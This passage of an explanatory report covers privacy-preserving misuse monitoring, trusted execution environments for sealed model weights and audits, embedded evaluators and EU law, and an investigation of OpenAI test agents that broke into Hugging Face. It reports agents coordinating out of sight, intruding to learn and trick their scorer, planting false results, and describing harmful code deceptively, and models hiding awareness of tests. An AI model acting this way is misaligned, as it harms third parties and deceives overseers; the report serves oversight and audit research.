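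If the records are stored with the customer, a thief who uses a stolen AI key to get into the rest of the customer's cloud account may reach them too. An attacker like the ShinyHunters affiliate who took over a victim's cloud systems might read a month of conversations, or delete the alerts before anyone opened them. Customers can reduce the risk by sending alerts to a separate system immediately and keeping the records in an account that ordinary employees' credentials don't open.

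Attackers who use keys from several customers are also hard to detect, because each victim sees only its own part of the campaign. OpenAI receives signals from all its customers and could notice the same category of signal at five of them in one afternoon. Anthropic wants to correlate activity across accounts, but the flags go to separate customers, and Amazon and Google run the monitoring on their own platforms. A group that used one victim's key on Bedrock and another's on Google's cloud might never be recognized as a single group.

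Both companies also want to catch AI agents that go wrong without any human intending it. OpenAI's example is an agent that keeps acting after someone has told it to stop. Pogorelec mentions agents that exploit software flaws to get into internal databases or other organisations' systems. The customer has good reason to act on an alert about such an agent, but the agent may have been working with an employee's permissions and, if those cover the storage, could alter or delete the record of what it did.

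The provider needs to know about these failures as well, because thousands of other customers use the same model. When OpenAI receives a signal that an agent exceeded its authority, it doesn't learn what instructions the agent had, which tools it used or how it justified the step. Engineers need those details to correct the model, so OpenAI depends on the customer to share them. Under EFS, Anthropic depends even more on customers choosing to report what they found.

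### When the flag is wrong

Suppose the firm that tests network defences loses its access because its work looked like an attack. Under PSP, it can find the conversations in its own storage and immediately see what happened. To persuade OpenAI, it can explain in general terms or share the text. But the text may describe a client's unrepaired security holes, which the firm has promised to keep secret. A law firm with privileged documents would face the same problem. The customers with the strongest reasons to want confidentiality are therefore the least able to share the conversations that would best support their case.

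OpenAI could accept a customer's explanation without seeing the text, but a criminal can write a plausible explanation too. OpenAI could also rely on what it knows about the customer from contracts and earlier dealings, but this favours large, established companies over small ones.

Wrong flags do less harm under EFS. The customer's own staff read the conversation, recognise it as ordinary work and close the case, so nobody loses access and no client's secrets leave the company. These reviews take time, though, and after a few hundred false alarms a security team may stop reading carefully. Wrong flags do less harm because the customer judges itself, which is also why EFS is weak against criminal customers.

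The real-time filters can still make mistakes under either design. A customer who thinks a filter wrongly blocked a request has to raise it with the provider.

### Suspected child abuse images

The exception to ZDR for suspected child sexual abuse images also applies under PSP. OpenAI scans images and files when a customer submits them and keeps any flagged image for a person to review, even for customers with Private Retention.

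US law requires a provider to report such material once it knows about it, but not to search for it. A report can start a criminal investigation, so a false one can seriously harm an innocent person. A category and a severity would be a very weak basis for a report. OpenAI has concluded that a person must review the material in these cases, and has built a way for one to do so.

Customers may well accept this exception, since few would defend the material. But the same mechanism would technically work for any other category of content, so only OpenAI's policy and the customer's contract keep the exception narrow. Anthropic's zero-retention agreements are worded more broadly and allow storage where needed "to comply with law or combat misuse".

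Inside a TEE, an exception like this would have to be part of the attested program. The program would detect the image and release it, encrypted for the review team. Anyone able to read the code could see the exception and what triggers it. A provider that left the exception out would not learn of the images, so it would have little to report.

### Whether a customer can check

In August, The Next Web pointed out that no outsider could yet test OpenAI's central claim that its system traces patterns across conversations without anyone at the company reading them. OpenAI has since published its implementation guide and a technical white paper. A customer can use these to compare the claim with the design and, in part, with what arrives in its own storage, but cannot use them to verify that OpenAI's servers behave as described.

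In the CBINEWS report, the analyst Gogia also says that verification is the hard part. Gogia calls the architecture itself entirely feasible, because security teams have worked with derived indicators for a generation. Convective points out that OpenAI promises only that its "personnel" will not see the content, so the company's systems could still read it.

The companies offer a partial check through customer-managed keys. Each use of a key is logged in the customer's own account, so secret bulk reading of stored records would leave a trace there. A customer who saw ten times as many decryptions as usual could ask why. But the log entry for a record opened by the provider's systems would look the same if an employee were also reading it. The log also covers only stored records, not the prompt when the model first processed it.

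Even a single bit of information can reveal a customer's secret, depending on how the signal's categories are defined. A scheme with 20 categories and 5 levels of severity has only 100 possible signals, each carrying less than 7 bits, but a category for "discusses a merger" would reveal to the provider which of its customers were about to buy a company. Customers therefore need to know the full list of categories and who can change it, as well as the format of the signal.

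Critics of weak monitoring worry instead that the software may miss misuse without anyone noticing. The endorsements from banks and technology companies in Anthropic's announcement are good evidence that EFS suits its buyers, but they don't show how much misuse it catches.

### Putting the checker inside the TEE

Tetali's argument for attestation over policy alone also applies to monitoring. The monitoring program would run inside a TEE and have no function that lets employees read the customer's data. The customer's key service would release the decryption key only to a machine that proves it is running the approved program.

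*On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026), written during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that protecting privacy and preventing misuse are compatible. A provider could require every request to pass through access controls, safety filters and audit logging inside the TEE, and outsiders could verify this. Companies already have a commercial reason to build most of this, because customers want to verify that nobody reads their data, and the check a customer's software makes at the start of a session is very similar to an auditor's.

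OpenAI's Private Inference, in a small test since November, is the obvious place to try this. Faisal reports that prompts and answers stay inside attested hardware, so any software that checks them on the server has to run there too. If OpenAI ran the PSP checker there and let outsiders examine it, that would remove much of the doubt about verification for Private Inference customers.

Apple, Google and Meta already use TEEs or similar hardware in consumer services, but these services suit filters on single requests better than searches for patterns over time. Gloria Z describes them as aiming to prove that the company cannot see user data at all. A filter that blocks a request or makes the model refuse is compatible with this aim, because nothing about the user leaves the machine. Searching for patterns is harder because Apple's servers keep no earlier requests to compare with, and Google's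 anonymous tokens hide who sent each request, although Google could still limit how many tokens it gives each account. The loss is probably small for WhatsApp message summaries, because few crimes depend on them. It would be larger for a service that gave anonymous users a frontier model with tools. Google's planned memory feature could make pattern searches possible, because a TEE that opens a user's stored history to answer a question could also check that history.

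Outsiders can trust a sealed checker only if someone has read its code, which for a classifier includes the weights that determine what counts as suspicious. If the provider publishes the weights, an attacker can download the classifier and learn in private what it misses. If the provider keeps them secret, customers can't tell whether the classifier flags material about their mergers. The provider could show the weights to an auditor under a confidentiality agreement and publish only their fingerprint. That may be acceptable, but customers would again have to trust an institution, in this case the auditor.

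Updates make this harder because attackers change their methods, so a provider has to retrain its classifiers often, and each new version has a new fingerprint. If every version waits for a review, the checker falls behind the attackers, but if versions go live unreviewed, the customer must again trust the provider. A provider could compromise by fixing the part of the program that controls what may leave the TEE, having it thoroughly reviewed, and updating the classifier behind it without review. A bad update could then harm privacy only by misusing the few categories that the fixed part allows.

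This monitoring also depends on the hardware being secure. Gloria Z considers the difficulty of auditing that hardware the biggest problem with using TEEs for AI governance. A TEE can assure a customer that only a flag's category and severity left the machine, but the provider still has to decide whether to close the account without seeing the text that was flagged, and a reviewer may have a thousand such flags.

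## Sealed model weights and outside audits

A TEE can hide a model's weights as well as a customer's text. If a developer decrypts the weights only inside attested machines, a thief who copies them from storage cannot use them. But an auditor can then examine the weights only through software that the developer has approved.

### How a developer seals the weights

Someone who steals a frontier model's weights gets a model that took hundreds of millions of dollars to train, and can then remove its safeguards. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026) cites research in which relatively few training examples were enough to remove them. For the paper, more than 20 leaders and experts ranked AI security priorities by importance, placing confidential computing fourth and audit protocols seventh. The paper discloses that several of its authors work for Irregular, which sells security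 assessments to AI companies.

Irregular used to be called Pattern Labs, and under that name it published a design with Anthropic. In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), the encrypted weights sit in ordinary cloud storage and a separate key service holds the key. Each time the model starts, the machines go through these steps:

1. A loader program starts inside the TEE and creates a temporary pair of keys, one public and one private.
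2. The loader sends the key service an attestation that includes the public key.
3. The key service checks that the attestation matches an approved program. If it does, the service encrypts the weights' key so that only this TEE can read it, and sends it back.
4. The loader decrypts the weights inside the TEE and runs the model.

The loader is not secret, because the developer and the cloud company both need to read its source code to check that it leaks nothing. It works with many models, so it rarely has to change.

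If the key service runs in the developer's cloud account, an intruder who takes over an administrator's login can edit the policy and get the key. RAND has defined five security levels for weights, the top two for models whose theft would be especially dangerous. At those levels, the key has to be created and kept inside the TEE, and the code has to be specified, audited and signed in advance. Pattern Labs and Anthropic add that a developer may want to seal such a model from the start of training, so that even the developer's own staff have no direct access to the weights.

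Gekker and colleagues describe a stricter device, a tamper-resistant module that can only run a model. It is probably several years from production. Thieves can also copy a model's abilities by distillation (training another model on its outputs), so the module might hide the chain of thought (the model's written reasoning) and report only the most likely next tokens. Auditors would then see less of a model's output than some outside testers do today.

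### What each level of access can answer

An auditor who sees only a model's outputs can find out whether it helps with dangerous requests and how well it scores on a test. Sealing the weights barely limits this auditor, because prompts and answers still pass in and out of the trusted execution environment.

However, a model's outputs can mislead evaluators. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, warns that models can detect when they are being tested and that more capable ones will probably be better at hiding that they have. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both produced reasoning that mentioned they might be in a test. An evaluator can find this in the chain of thought only if the developer shares it and the model's suspicion appears there.

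To answer some questions about a model, auditors need access to its weights and its activations (the intermediate numbers it computes while processing a text). *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* lists suppressed capabilities, covert mechanisms and incompletely removed hazardous knowledge among the problems that output tests cannot reliably detect. Suppose a developer says it has removed a model's knowledge of a dangerous virus. If the model answers "I don't know" to questions about the virus, the knowledge may be gone or the model may have learned not to mention it. An auditor with access to the activations can look for signs that the model still distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. With the weights, the auditor can also check whether a little further training brings the knowledge back.

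Other questions are about how the developer made the model, and auditors could not answer most of them even with a full copy of the weights. They would need the training record: the data, the rewards, the checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) and transcripts of what the model did. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) similarly points out that outside testing cannot confirm that a company fine-tuned a model as agreed, or that the model it serves is the expected checkpoint.

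| Access | Questions it can answer | What stays unknown | Effect of sealing the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Does the model help with dangerous requests? How well does it score? | Whether it hid an ability or noticed the test | Almost none |
| Activations and weights | Is a capability gone or only suppressed? Does the model internally recognise a test? | What in training caused the behaviour | The auditor's tools must be part of the approved code |
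| Training record | Did training reward deception? Did the developer follow its stated procedure? Has the model misbehaved in internal use? | Anything the developer did not record | Little, unless training also runs in a TEE that keeps few records |

Sealing affects the middle row most. A TEE switches off breakpoints, traces and other debugging features because an attacker could use them to copy the weights. Tools for studying a model's internals work much like these features. An auditor who writes a new tool changes the program, and the key service will not release the key until somebody approves the new version.

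Auditors seldom had access to model weights even before developers began sealing them. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) gives developers' fear of leaks as the main reason. Even the size of the weights can be sensitive. If a trusted execution environment (TEE) removes that fear, it could give auditors more access than they have now, and several groups have tried to build audits on this idea.

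An audit of the weights covers only part of a product. RUSI (2026), a British security think tank, distinguishes the model from the system that a company builds around it. Filters and instructions in that system can change what users get from the same weights. Attestation can cover some of the system as well as the model. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft service whose published policy specifies the approved versions of the model, the software that runs it and the system prompt.

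### Attestable Audits

A developer does not want to give an auditor its weights, and the auditor does not want to give the developer its test questions, since the developer could train the model on them. Users have a third problem, which is that they can't tell whether the model that passed the test is the one answering them. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, propose a protocol that deals with all of this in three steps:

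1. **Preparation.** This step is optional. The developer sends its encrypted model to a TEE, which makes a smaller version by rounding the weights. The TEE signs a statement that links the fingerprints of the two versions.
2. **Audit.** The developer uploads the encrypted model, and the auditor uploads encrypted test code and data. The TEE runs the test and releases one overall result. It also signs a statement that ties this result to the fingerprints of the model, the code and the data, and the statement goes into a public log.
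3. **Use.** A TEE that serves the model to users first checks it against the log and stops if the fingerprint is wrong. Every answer comes with a signed statement that links the prompt, the answer, the model and its audit result. If the answer is harmful, the user can show this statement to a regulator as evidence that the audit missed something.

The prototype ran on AWS Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's version of a TEE. Enclaves could not use a GPU at the time, so the model ran on an ordinary processor. The researchers used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with its weights rounded to 4 bits and gave it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions; a summarisation test; and ToxicChat, which they used to measure how often the model gave toxic replies.

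| Setup | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | MMLU accuracy | Toxic replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TEE, 4 processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% | 2.4% |
| No TEE, 4 cores | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% | 2.0% |
| No TEE, 8 cores at the same hourly price as the TEE | 3.54 | $3.01 | 48.6% | 1.7% |
| No TEE, GPU, weights not rounded to 4 bits | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% | 2.6% |

The paper gives the cost of running in the TEE as 2.2 times that of a processor without one and 21.7 times that of a GPU. The second figure seems to compare the processor without a TEE to the GPU, since the ratio of their prices (2.61 ÷ 0.12) is about 21.7. By the paper's prices, the TEE costs about 48 times as much as the GPU. It is also about 110 times slower.

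The difference in cost hardly matters at this scale. A test in which the model writes a million tokens would cost $58 in the TEE and $1.20 on the GPU. But it would take more than six days instead of about an hour and a half, which would be a problem for an auditor with a deadline. Most of the delay comes from running without a GPU, since the TEE slowed the same four cores by only 10%. Schnabl and colleagues expect the overhead to fall to about five times with GPUs that support confidential computing. That estimate may be too pessimistic, because Biderman and colleagues lost little performance on an H100.

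The preparation step is the weakest part of the protocol. It lets a developer audit the small version and deploy the large one, on the assumption that they behave alike. In the prototype, the rounded model scored 7.5 percentage points lower on MMLU than the GPU version, although a shorter context also contributed to the gap. With a difference of that size, an audit of the rounded model could miss a dangerous ability in the full one. An auditor would do better to insist on testing the deployed version.

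Both sides must also trust the hardware's maker. They could run the audit on TEEs from several makers to let users choose which attestation to believe, but a flaw in any one TEE could then leak the weights or the test.

### Secret questions for a commercial model

Google DeepMind (2026) reported in August that it had tried what it calls double-blind evaluation on GPUs in its own cloud. The evaluators kept their prompts secret and Google kept the weights secret. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes how PySyft, the nonprofit's open-source software, managed the exchange. AVERI, an auditing institute, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unreleased prompts from the benchmark group MLCommons. Singapore's AI safety institute then tested the same model with its own prompts.

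The Google trial was an advance on an earlier trial by the same group. In OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, the UK's AI Security Institute supplied a biology dataset, and Anthropic supplied an open-source model as a stand-in for its own. The Google trial used a commercial product, although a small one that was well behind the frontier by August 2026.

Keeping the test questions secret from the developer makes the score more credible, because the developer cannot have trained the model on them. But the evaluators saw only the output of the agreed test, so the score could still have misled them if the model detected the test and changed its behaviour.

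### Looking inside a sealed model

Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, has argued for some time that outside evaluators need to see more than a model's outputs. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) argue in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* that hidden risks may show up only in a model's internals. In June 2026, Pour Demain and Tinfoil, a company that rents out TEEs, published a trial of how such access could work.

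Researchers ran GLM-5.1, a Chinese model with about 744 billion parameters, in a trusted execution environment (TEE) with eight NVIDIA H200 GPUs. Inside the TEE, they attached vllm-lens, an open-source tool from the UK's AI Security Institute that copies the model's activations as each layer runs. The evaluator could therefore study how the model processed a text without holding the weights, and access controls limited and recorded what left the TEE.

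Pour Demain's architecture also lets an evaluator alter activations and see how the model's behaviour changes, trace which parts of the model handle a text, and measure how strongly each part of the input affects the answer. It does not give the evaluator the weights. The evaluator also cannot yet use vllm-lens for everything that researchers do with model internals, because it works only with the main stream of numbers that passes from layer to layer.

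The trial protected no secrets, because anyone can download GLM-5.1. SemiAnalysis notes that the model's makers released it under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. The trial shows that the method works on a model of this size, but no company had to risk secret weights.

McCann-Sayles and Verma report a slowdown of 33 to 38%, compared with the 5 to 7% they say is typical of confidential computing. Producing a token takes a long series of instructions, which the processor normally records once and the GPU then replays. The inspection tool cannot copy anything during a replay, so it has to turn recording off. The processor then sends each instruction separately over a link that the TEE encrypts, and the small delays add up.

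In the most detailed set of timings, a run took 0.445 seconds without a TEE and 0.494 seconds with one. With the inspection tool attached, those times rose to 1.567 and 2.168 seconds. Inspection therefore made a run without a TEE take about 3.5 times as long, and the TEE added 38% to that. For GLM-5.1, the TEE added 33.4%. An auditor who accepts the delay from inspection will probably accept the extra delay from the TEE.

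The volume of data is a bigger problem. Suppose a model has 80 layers and each produces 8,000 two-byte numbers per token. A conversation of 1,000 tokens then yields 80 × 8,000 × 2 × 1,000 bytes, or 1.28 GB. After about 580 conversations, the auditor would have roughly 744 GB, the size of a 744-billion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter. A developer could reasonably worry about how much this data reveals about the weights, even though it isn't a copy of them.

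*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes a standard interface that gives evaluators useful signals without giving them the weights, and a controlled exit that limits how much they can take out. An evaluator would have to do most of the analysis inside the TEE and leave with a summary, which is workable if they already know what to summarise.

### A language model as go-between

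Answering a question like "Did the company train this model on its own chain of thought?" requires reading code and training records, because benchmarks can't settle it. The company may not want outsiders to see this material, so one proposal is to have an open-source language model read it inside a TEE.

The auditor and the developer first sign a plan that specifies the inputs, the language model, its instructions and what it may release. The developer then sends in its records, encrypted so that only the TEE can decrypt them, and the language model answers the auditor's question. The plan can restrict the release to a single yes or no. An auditor who asked one such question a week would learn at most 52 bits a year, too little to reveal any sizable trade secret.

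If the language model wrongly reports a violation, the developer can submit more evidence or a second question for the TEE to evaluate. A dishonest developer might plant text in its records to trick the model into a wrong answer. Because the model is open, the developer could first test this text on its own copy. The proposed defence is to approve several models and have the TEE pick one at random, so that the trick would have to work on all of them.

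The auditor also cannot tell whether the developer sent in all of its records. A truthful "no" about one set of files is weak evidence if the training in question left its traces in another. The proposal would therefore send a person into the company at regular intervals to check that the TEE is still connected to the real systems and to look for new questions. This means the design still depends on auditor visits, which it might otherwise have made unnecessary. A prototype runs, but its makers warn that it is not yet secure.

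### Questions nobody thought to ask

All of these audits work best when the auditor knows what to test for. A national institute with a good test of whether models help with biological weapons can run it on every new model and publish a result that the developer cannot easily fake, subject to the weaknesses of attestation. But auditors often start without knowing what is wrong. They read some transcripts, notice something odd and change the next test to follow up.

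Anthropic's models had unintended access to the internet during one evaluation. Routine monitoring missed the problem, and the company found it only when it reviewed the stored runs. An auditor who had agreed in advance to measure how well the models did the tasks might have received a normal-looking score and no sign that anything was wrong.

TEE hardware allows exploration, since the developer could approve a flexible tool and let the auditor use it freely inside the TEE. The Tinfoil trial goes some way towards this. But the more flexible the tool, the harder it is for the developer to be sure that nothing valuable gets out, so developers will tend to approve narrow ones. If an investigation needed 40 new versions of a tool and each approval took two days, the auditor would spend 80 days waiting. An auditor with ordinary access could try several versions in an afternoon.

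A TEE also does not help an auditor talk to the engineers, who may know about a problem that no test has measured. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists protection against blind spots as one reason to bring in outsiders. If the developer must approve every question beforehand, the outsiders may end up sharing its blind spots.

### OpenAI's assessors on site

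On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced a different arrangement, in which outside researchers work within the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four AI safety and research organisations. The details below come from Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), which quotes the agreements at length, and from the assessors' announcements, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

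| Assessor | Question | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Do models try to undermine their developers' control, and would OpenAI notice? | Released and unreleased models, checkpoints, relevant training data, monitoring systems and some researchers; six people for four months |
| Goodfire | What do a model's internals reveal about problems in training? | Model internals; OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |
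| METR | How did models misbehave in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning (training by reward)? | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce | How well do OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour? | A handful of models, raw chains of thought, selected tests and many transcripts; six weeks from early December |

These assessors can access the training record, which none of the TEE trials made available. METR may set its own priorities within the agreed limits and change its searches and experiments as it learns more. Gekker and colleagues mention a precedent from the nuclear industry, where the US regulator keeps at least two inspectors full-time at every operating reactor.

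In the pilot, OpenAI protects its secrets mainly through rules for the people involved. It approves each member of Transluce's team, provides the devices they work on and can ask for redactions before publication. Transluce may ask for more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will report publicly what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

The arrangement is narrower than the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who complains that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem to have real permission to talk to staff. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo's team,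 the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation, so an employee worried about safety might well keep quiet. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. It is also not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which may be the company's most capable. Its full report goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board rather than to the public, so somebody besides the company's managers will read it.

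Audits run in a TEE have an advantage in publication. In Attestable Audits, the result goes into a public log, and the developer cannot remove a number it dislikes. An embedded assessor is much more likely to discover an unexpected problem but needs the company's permission to publish some of the evidence. The two methods would work well together, because an auditor could turn a problem the assessor found into a fixed test and run it in a TEE on every later model.

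### What the law can demand

Mowshowitz points out that nobody was forcing OpenAI to give assessors access. A company can end a voluntary arrangement when it becomes inconvenient. Government institutes in Britain and the United States have also tested models largely by agreement with the developers. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but it gives the state no general right to test a model.

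Article 92 of the European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose AI model when the documents it has requested are not enough to judge whether the provider complies with the Act, or when it is investigating a serious risk to the Union as a whole, for instance after a warning from its scientific panel. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation, and can request access to the model "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code".

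If a provider intentionally or negligently fails to give access, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also require a provider to restrict a model or take it off the market. The Act's rules for these models began to apply in August 2025, and the power to fine followed on 2 August 2026. Providers whose models were already on the market when the rules began have until August 2027 to comply.

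The article does not mention weights or activations, but "further appropriate technical means" looks broad enough to cover access to them when outputs cannot answer a question. A provider could argue that an API is enough, and for many questions it would be right. OpenMined's *Model Access for Evaluations* summarises a brief in which the think tank Pour Demain in effect supports the broader reading, arguing that evaluations under the Act's code of practice should combine tests of outputs with deeper access.

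A provider probably could not lawfully avoid scrutiny under the Act by sealing its weights, because the Act makes no exception for sealed models. It requires the Commission to protect trade secrets, including source code, so secrecy is a reason to handle the material carefully but a weak reason to refuse access to it. Gekker and colleagues take the same view of audits in general. They suggest vetted assessors and strict rules for handling data, but say that concerns about proprietary information should not become a veto.

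Sealing may affect the form of access. A provider could offer the Commission's experts a session inside a TEE instead of a copy of the weights, and EU law generally expects authorities to choose the less intrusive of two equally effective methods. The Commission could still object if the TEE allowed only questions that the provider had approved, because the provider would then control what the experts could test.

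The hardest case is a model whose weights are sealed even from its developer, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest for the most dangerous models. The developer could truthfully say that it has no readable copy to hand over. In most designs, however, it would still decide which programs may receive the decryption key, so it could approve one written by the Commission's experts. A developer could in theory build a system that never accepts a new program, and would then be unable to comply. But it would have created that obstacle while knowing about the law, and a court could easily call that negligent.

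## Investigating incidents when records are sealed or deleted

An auditor can work with sealed weights because the auditor and the developer agree beforehand on what may leave the TEE. Incident investigators arrive afterward and have to rely on whatever records were kept. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI had kept most of what the agents wrote and let outside researchers read it, so the case gives a rough idea of what investigators would miss without such records.

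### Questions and records

An investigator has to establish what someone asked the AI system to do, what the system did, which tools and accounts it used, which version of the model ran, and who could have intervened. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, also wants investigators to find out whether an agent tried to deceive people, whether it would have done something worse in other circumstances, and which training runs encouraged the behaviour. METR says outside researchers would need to rerun the models, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data.

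The table below matches the five basic questions to records. It assumes that a customer runs an agent on a provider's model. "Customer-held logs" means a complete copy of prompts and outputs in the customer's own storage.

| Question | Record that answers it | Ordinary logging | Zero retention | Customer-held logs | TEE that keeps nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What did someone ask? | Prompts, standing instructions, messages from other agents | Provider has it until deletion | Only if the customer kept a copy | Customer has it | Only if the customer kept a copy |
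| What did the model do, and why? | Outputs, commands to tools, chain of thought | Provider has all of it | Outputs and commands if the customer kept them; rarely the raw reasoning | Outputs and commands; rarely the raw reasoning | Same as zero retention |
| Which tools and accounts did it use? | Commands, plus the logs of the services it reached | Both | The other services' logs | Both | The other services' logs |
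| Which version ran? | Deployment records or an attestation | Provider's deployment records | Provider's deployment records | Version name in the log, plus the provider's records | Attestation, if the client saved it |
| Who could have intervened? | Alerts, staff messages, interviews | Survives | Survives, with fewer alerts | Survives, split between two companies | Survives, with few alerts |

Customers rarely get a model's raw chain of thought, because providers treat it as a trade secret. METR quoted more than 100 passages of it in a private report to OpenAI, which limited the public version to 30. A customer whose logs record every command an agent gave may therefore still not know why the agent gave them.

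A TEE can provide better evidence of the model version than ordinary logging. Deployment records show what the provider believes it was running, but a saved attestation lets an investigator compare model fingerprints. The logs of outside services also survive whatever arrangement the AI provider uses, because the provider doesn't control them. According to The Decoder, Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days in a forensic analysis.

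### What METR had to work with

The outside researchers published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two came from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI, spread over three visits between 29 July and 16 August, and had these materials:

- About 1.2 million entries from an unsanctioned message board that the agents had set up, which came to more than 70,000 messages and files.
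- About 1,300 transcripts of individual agents with their raw chains of thought, many of them millions of tokens long.
- Conversations with nine OpenAI researchers.
- Free use of OpenAI's models to analyse all this, worth roughly $400,000.

They found that about 1,200 agents communicated on the board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

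Investigators could have counted agents and identified models without reading much, but they could not have established the motive that way. According to METR, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how their test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. Stealing the answers mattered less because many agents were already convinced that their task had no legitimate solution. OpenAI's report describes the aim as finding or stealing solutions, and an outsider who saw only which data the agents took would probably have agreed.

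METR also had to read the transcripts to detect concealment. At least 96 of them, over 7%, contained false results that agents had planted in the record of their own commands. The agents' reasoning indicated that they usually hoped to fool the scorer. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, writes in a summary with the same title that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

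Even these records had gaps. The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so METR reconstructed them and checked the method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. METR saw only one transcript from before 6 July. On that date, OpenAI replaced the server that hosted an earlier message board, which erased the board's messages from the working system. OpenAI says it preserved the old server's storage, so copies may still exist, but METR did not work from them.

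METR also couldn't query the internal research model, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. OpenAI said its own researchers had no access either. This was a sensible way to contain a dangerous model, but it meant that nobody in the investigation could test whether the model would do the same thing again, or something worse.

To estimate how much was missing, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and searched their transcripts for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that they had transcripts from the agents responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity. Many of those transcripts had gaps, though, so METR had records of a little over 90% of the activity.

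The investigation improved a great deal when OpenAI supplied more data. For the first two visits, METR worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the third, OpenAI added a broader set of 1,196 transcripts, chosen because the agents had been in contact with the board. METR significantly revised its report after both return visits. Until the third visit, the investigators thought a recurring word in the messages meant a phase of some project, but it was the name of an agent that was coordinating much of the work. An investigator who could only submit questions for approval might never have discovered that mistake.

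Three people could not read this much text in six days, so METR gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the incident. Sol made errors that the investigators took some time to catch, including missing a large amount of data and reporting nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to describe events from the point of view of the agent it was reading about. For example, when an agent gave a harmful code change an innocent description, Sol's summary did not make clear that the description was deceptive.

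METR noticed no lies in Sol's analysis but could not rule them out. The investigators could still open a transcript and check. If a language model reads records inside a TEE and releases only its conclusion, people outside cannot check that conclusion against the records.

### The same incident with sealed records

The table below is a thought experiment. It shows how far investigators could have answered METR's seven questions if nobody could open the July transcripts, and then if nobody could open the message board either. OpenAI was both provider and user in this case, and a company would not normally hide its own tests from itself. But a customer could run a thousand agents on a hosted model, and the provider might be unable to read any of their transcripts.

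| METR's question | Transcripts sealed | Transcripts and messages sealed |
|---|---|---|
| Which models took part? | Yes, from records of the runs | Mostly, with rougher shares |
| What instructions did they have? | The original task, and requests from other agents | The original task, from whoever wrote it |
| What happened, and in what order? | Most of it | An outline, from server logs and Hugging Face |
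| What was the agents' reasoning? | Only what they told one another | No |
| Did they try to conceal their actions? | Their plans, but not how often they carried them out | Hardly at all |
| Did they work together? | Yes | A strong suspicion, from timing and shared passwords |
| Did the test itself contribute? | Probably | Partly |

Investigators would still have discovered whose agents they were, because the two companies made the connection by comparing ordinary security records, without needing to read a transcript. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company's alert on 19 July came from unusual requests to its identity and permissions systems. The next day, responders found Hugging Face passwords among files that the agents had stored in an outside account. During its own response, Hugging Face had already replaced two of those passwords and had seen the same outside account and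 the name of an OpenAI server.

The answer to who could have intervened would also have been much the same. OpenAI lists several chances to do so. In late May, an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet when they should not have. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert and responders traced it to the test, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that someone had taken over a server the agents used. OpenAI fixed what it had found and resumed the tests on 7 July. The agents got into Hugging Face's systems four days later.

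All of this comes from alerts and staff decisions, which sealing prompts would not affect. But METR's agreement with the company excluded OpenAI's safeguards and response, so the only detailed public account of the missed chances is OpenAI's own.

Sealing the transcripts would have hidden the agents' reasons, which affect the remedy. A company that thinks its agents wanted the answers will guard the answers better. If METR's reading is right, the test should also be fixed, because its makers estimate that 30 to 40% of its targets cannot be broken into in the intended way. Investigators could have found that estimate elsewhere, but they needed the transcripts to learn that the agents expected the scorer to read them and punish cheating. The agents did much of their work to get around this check, which OpenAI's version of the test did not have.

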